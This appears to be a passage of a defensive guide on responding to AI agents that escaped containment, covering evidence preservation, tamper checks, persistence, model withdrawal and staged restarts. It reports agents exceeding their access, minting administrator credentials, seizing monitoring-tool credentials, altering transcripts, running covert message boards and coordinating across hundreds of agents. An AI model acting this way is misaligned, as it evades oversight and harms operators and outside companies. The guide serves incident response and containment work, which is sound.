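| Network and login records | Which services the agents reached, under which accounts | Automatic deletion, or tampering by agents with administrator access |
| The model version and its settings | Whether the behaviour recurs in a test | Further training, or replacement by a newer version |

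The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, recommends keeping at least the prompts, the model's outputs, its tool calls and its searches of any connected document store. Microsoft points out that the same prompt may produce something different tomorrow, so responders can't count on regenerating a lost transcript. If they save the exact model version, instructions, tools and settings, they can still rerun the task many times and estimate how often the behaviour occurs.

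NIST, NSA and CISA recommend single-use infrastructure where possible, so that each run gets a fresh environment. This keeps whatever one agent leaves behind from affecting the next. But if the software deletes the environment when a run ends, halting the agents also deletes the evidence. The operator can avoid this by having the software move the disk to locked storage whenever a responder ends a run.

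Responders should also suspend the automatic deletion of logs immediately. According to OpenAI, agents wrote their first known file to the package server on 20 April, 76 days before responders took the server offline. A company that keeps its logs for 30 days would have lost those from the start of such an incident before anyone looked for them.

Responders should preserve the original timestamps on each copy. METR had to reconstruct the times of messages on the board and warns of small errors, which could hide which of two agents acted first. Responders should also record a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that changes if the file is altered, and store the hashes where the agents can't reach them.

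### Saving evidence without giving the agents more time

Copying an agent's memory gives the agent more time to act, unless the responder freezes its process first. A frozen process gets no computing time, so the agent can't take another step, but its memory stays intact. The responder blocks new launches, cuts the network connection, freezes the agents, copies what they need and then ends the processes.

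Suppose 1,000 agents each use 32 gigabytes of memory, and the storage system can take in 10 gigabytes a second. Copying one agent's memory takes about three seconds, but copying the memory of all 1,000 takes about 53 minutes. If the agents are frozen, the delay only leaves machines idle. If they are still running, the responder should copy the memory of a few central agents at most and terminate the rest immediately.

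Freezing is unreliable if the agents control the machine that is supposed to freeze them, as OpenAI's agents did on the afternoon of 19 July. It also has no effect on scripts they have started elsewhere. If the agents are attacking another company or could destroy data, and the responder can't freeze them reliably, it is better to stop them and lose the memory. This loss matters less if operators send transcripts and logs to separate storage while the agents work.

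### Which records the agents could not have changed

A record is independent of an agent if the agent could neither change it nor choose what went into it. An agent's own notes and status reports are not independent. A transcript is independent only if software outside the agent's reach wrote and stored it. Other records likely to be independent are the model server's log of each request and output, the network gateway's log of connections, and the cloud provider's log of account activity.

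These records can stop being independent of the agents partway through an incident. Agents obtained credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool at 14:43 on 19 July, so investigators have more reason to trust its records from before then. The same problem applies to an outside company's logs if agents became administrators there, as they did on several Hugging Face clusters.

METR and Redwood Research found that agents had made small alterations to about 7% of the transcripts the two organizations evaluated. OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. Both can be true if the graders and monitors use a separate record. OpenAI also says that the models were very open about these attempts in their written reasoning, and that it found little evidence that they tried to mislead human reviewers.

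Responders can check for tampering by comparing a random sample of transcripts with an independent record. If agents altered 7% of the transcripts, a sample of 42 has a 95% chance of including at least one altered transcript. A clean sample makes widespread tampering unlikely, but any transcript outside the sample could still have been altered, so responders should check every transcript from the most important agents.

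People can't read all of this material. Johnson reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that AI companies now rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models in test environments, because there is so much data. The October guidance cautions against relying on AI systems alone, and METR describes the AI agents it used for its own analysis as often unreliable. A person should at least read the evidence behind each important decision, such as the transcripts that supposedly show a workload is safe to restart.

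### Where an incident survives a clean-up

Rebuilding the affected servers removes much of what agents leave behind, but there are several other places to check:

| Place | What may survive there | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Agent memory | Notes that later runs load | Save a copy, then empty the memory or restore an older version |
| Shared caches | Messages, keys, altered software | Empty the cache and refill it from the original sources |
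| Scheduled jobs | Scripts that start later | Compare every job with a list of approved ones |
| Created accounts | Access under a new name | Disable them, along with their tokens and anything they created |
| Outside storage | Stolen data, tools, relays | Save a copy, then have the files removed |
| Model weights | Tendencies learned in training | Withdraw, retrain or restrict the model |

Many agents keep notes between runs so that they don't have to relearn a company's procedures. If an agent has noted a way around an approval rule, its next run may load that note as ordinary advice. Clearing the memory removes the note, but also months of useful ones. Restoring a version saved before the trouble began keeps some of the useful notes, but the operator has to know when that was.

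A server backup can also be too recent to be clean. A backup of OpenAI's package server from early June would have contained the first message board, which began in May. NIST, NSA and CISA advise operators to prepare clean recovery baselines, meaning copies known to be good. The operator has to keep these copies where agents can't write to them.

The leftover key that agents used on 19 July was in a part of the package server's cache that anyone could read without logging in. According to OpenAI, earlier agents had also left the material to decrypt it and code for using it. The agents could then make new administrator credentials whenever they wanted without running a hidden program on the server, so even a thorough search for such a program would have found nothing. Agents had also exchanged messages on a second copy of the package server by 17 June, so responders need to check every copy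 of a shared service, not only the one that set off the alarm.

A scheduled job can start at a set time or after an event, such as a change to a program's source code. On 13 July, agents proposed a change to one of Hugging Face's private code repositories. The proposal triggered an automatic process that ran their code. Nobody merged the change, but if someone had, Hugging Face could have reinstalled the agents' code every time it rebuilt a server from that repository.

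Deleting the accounts that agents created may leave behind other things the agents set up with them. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents created load balancers, which pass incoming traffic to internal servers. This may have exposed part of the company's research infrastructure to the internet. Ten days earlier, agents had obtained access tokens that were valid for a year.

Outside storage is easy to overlook because the operator doesn't own it. On 26 May, agents set up relay programs on Hugging Face's platform, more than six weeks before the attack there. OpenAI has no evidence that the two are connected. During the July response, OpenAI both saved and removed the agents' files on another outside service. If responders had deleted the files without saving them, they might have missed the credentials that revealed the link to Hugging Face.

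### When the model carries the behaviour

If a model learned a tendency from training during the incident, rebuilding the server doesn't remove it, because the operator stores the weights separately and reloads them afterwards. Nobody can find and delete the behaviour as they would a file, because training spreads its effects over a very large number of weights.

The behaviour can also pass to other models. Developers often make a new model by training an existing one further, or by distillation, which means training the new model on another model's outputs. Transcripts from the incident may also end up in training data. OpenAI plans to evaluate internal models that serve as teachers for distillation, and to improve its filtering of AI-generated data that could reinforce misaligned behaviour. To find every model that has picked up the behaviour, responders need to know which models were built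 from the affected one and which were trained on its outputs.

Withdrawing the model is the quickest remedy. OpenAI moved the persistent model's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. The company can no longer use the model, but it can still study the behaviour if it keeps a protected copy.

The developer could save some of the model's value by going back to a checkpoint from before the behaviour appeared, repairing the tasks and scoring that rewarded it, and retraining. OpenAI is also expanding its use of models that score behaviour during reinforcement learning and discourage unsafe actions. But it can be hard to know how far back to go. OpenAI believes that its agents' use of improvised channels grew out of training with an official collaboration tool. If so, removing the tasks that rewarded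 cheating might not remove the habit. And if the developer penalises only what its monitors catch, the model may learn to avoid getting caught.

The operator can also keep the model but restrict its use, for example to single agents with no network access or shared storage. This is reasonable for low-risk work, but it depends on containment, which agents running on this model may have already defeated.

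Deciding how many related models to withdraw is also difficult. The agents that used the leftover key on 19 July ran on a model from the same family as OpenAI's then-unreleased Astra. OpenAI describes Astra as distinct because it had different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour. This is a good reason to expect some difference, but finding out how much requires testing both models.

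### Conditions for restarting

Practice 7 of the October guidance is to verify and strengthen containment before agents resume. OpenAI strengthened its package server on 5 and 6 July, but agents were on the internet within hours of the restart on 7 July. A determined attempt to break out of the rebuilt system might have exposed the problem first. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that both people and AI systems attack the controls, but that AI systems do so only where they couldn't harm critical systems by acting outside their limits. That caution is especially important after an incident, because the AI tester might misbehave as well.

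A cautious operator could require all of the following before a restart:

1. Investigators can explain why the agents acted as they did, as well as how they got out.
2. Responders have checked every place where something could survive.
3. People who did not build the new controls have tried to get past them and failed.
4. Staff can see what the agents are doing and stop all of them within a set time.
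5. A named executive who knows the remaining risks has approved the restart.

The fourth condition matches observability and controllability, the two criteria that Japan AISI proposes for evaluating AI systems. The first condition may be impossible to meet for months, because separating a learned tendency from the effect of a task can take long experiments. Until then, the operator should restart only work that would remain safe even if the agents tried the same thing again.

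OpenAI decides separately whether to restart each workload, which has to meet requirements for its environment, network access, instructions, monitoring and review. The company did not automatically clear even its lower-risk cyber evaluations. This approach lets ordinary work resume without waiting until a hacking evaluation is safe. However, a review of one workload may miss what can pass between workloads, as messages did between training runs and the hacking evaluation. Each approval should therefore cover the services that the workload shares with others.

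An operator that wants to restart has an interest in finding that it is safe to do so. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group and a committee of its foundation's board oversee the company's safety practices, and OpenAI says its repairs went through these reviews. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend independent outside auditors. Johnson reports criticism that OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a few small organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, instead of established security firms. The criticism is reasonable for containment, which security firms have long experience in testing. But those firms may know less about whether a model still has a dangerous tendency, so an operator may need both kinds of auditor.

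### What a clean test proves

Suppose the operator repairs the system and reruns the tasks 1,000 times without a recurrence. If each run independently has a probability *p* of a recurrence, the chance that *n* runs are all clean is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/*n*, a test of this size would have less than a 5% chance of finding no failures.

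| Clean test runs | Upper bound on the rate | Recurrences this allows in 20,000 real runs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 3% | about 600 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 60 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 6 |
| 60,000 | 0.005% | 1 |

The true rate may be zero, but 1,000 clean test runs can't rule out 60 recurrences in 20,000 real runs. To lower that bound to one recurrence, the operator needs three times as many test runs as real ones. This is rarely practical, so if even one recurrence would be unacceptable, the operator also has to rely on containment.

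The test runs must also resemble the real work. Suppose the behaviour occurs only on hard tasks, like the 22% of ExploitGym that no OpenAI model had solved. Then 1,000 runs spread evenly over the evaluation would include only 220 relevant ones. The bound for hard tasks would be 3/220, or about 1.4%, which would allow 273 recurrences in 20,000 runs of hard tasks. A model may also behave better in a test than at work if it recognises the test.

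### Why small tests miss group behaviour

The formula assumes that no run affects another. In July, one agent's actions affected hundreds of others. METR randomly sampled 30 agents' transcripts and found that nine of the agents had received assignments that traced back to a single coordinator. Some agents also risked failing their own tasks by running experiments so that the group could learn from the results, and together the agents achieved things that none of them could have done alone.

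If 1,000 agents share a server, misbehavior can spread from one agent to the rest, so testing them together counts as one trial rather than 1,000 independent ones. Suppose the operator tests ten separate groups of 100 agents and sees no misbehavior in any of them. For an outbreak that spreads through a group, *n* is only 10, and the exact upper bound on its probability is about 26% per group.

Even this bound applies only to groups of 100. A message board needs one agent to write and another to read, so the number of possible pairs matters. A hundred agents form 4,950 pairs, while 10,000 agents form almost 50 million. An operator that tests 100 separate groups of 100 has run 10,000 agents but covered only 1% of the pairs in a single group of 10,000.

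A small test may also include no agent that would start a board. If one agent in 20,000 would start one, a test with 1,000 agents has a 95% chance of including none. A deployment of 20,000 agents has a 63% chance of including at least one, and many other agents may then join the board, as about 1,200 did in July.

The operator can put a harmless invitation in the shared storage and count how many agents respond, rather than wait for such a rare agent to appear. If it also gives each agent its own copy of every shared service, the runs are much closer to independent, so the 3/*n* bound becomes more reliable.

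### A staged return

Since a test at full scale is rarely possible, the operator should treat the restart as a continuation of the test, starting with a few agents and adding more in stages. Doubling the number of agents multiplies the possible pairs by only about four, compared with about 100 for a tenfold increase. Seven doublings would bring 100 agents to 12,800 in two weeks if each stage lasts two days.

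The stages have to be long enough for trouble to develop. In July, the main message board began about 26 hours after the start of the earliest run that METR examined, so a six-hour stage would have ended before it appeared. The agents should also have the same budgets and tasks of the same difficulty as in the full deployment.

Before each stage, the operator should decide which events will halt it, such as any connection to an unapproved address. A staged return also requires close monitoring, or the operator might keep adding agents after problems have started.

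OpenAI is adding tripwires, which are decoys meant to reveal an agent that touches them. It is also adding software that regularly tests whether the controls still work, and it warns that changes to a system often open gaps by accident. Approval to restart should therefore lapse after any major change to the agents, the model or the network, and the operator should test the controls again before renewing it.

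### Telling the people affected

The guidance's last three practices concern affected parties, the government and the public. The operator needs to tell affected companies, long before it is ready to restart, which systems the agents entered and when, which credentials they took and whether they have stopped. It should report stolen credentials immediately, even while still investigating, because someone could use them in the meantime.

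Developers need details of any flaws the agents used in their software. OpenAI worked with the developer of its package server to reproduce the flaws and check the repairs. Other customers may run the same software, so the operator should normally wait for a repair before publishing technical details.

NIST, NSA and CISA also advise operators to set up a channel for reports from outsiders. This helps only if the victim can work out whose agents were involved, which Hugging Face could not do at first.

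Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, criticises the guidance for leaving victims "dangerously exposed". It does have limits for victims, since it is not written mainly for the companies that agents might attack. It is also voluntary, though NSA strongly encourages every organisation that uses such AI to adopt it.

Operators can't notify anyone of an incident they haven't noticed. Johnson reports that many researchers at AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred over the summer. Companies that the escaped agents entered may have to discover the intrusion from their own logs, as Hugging Face did.
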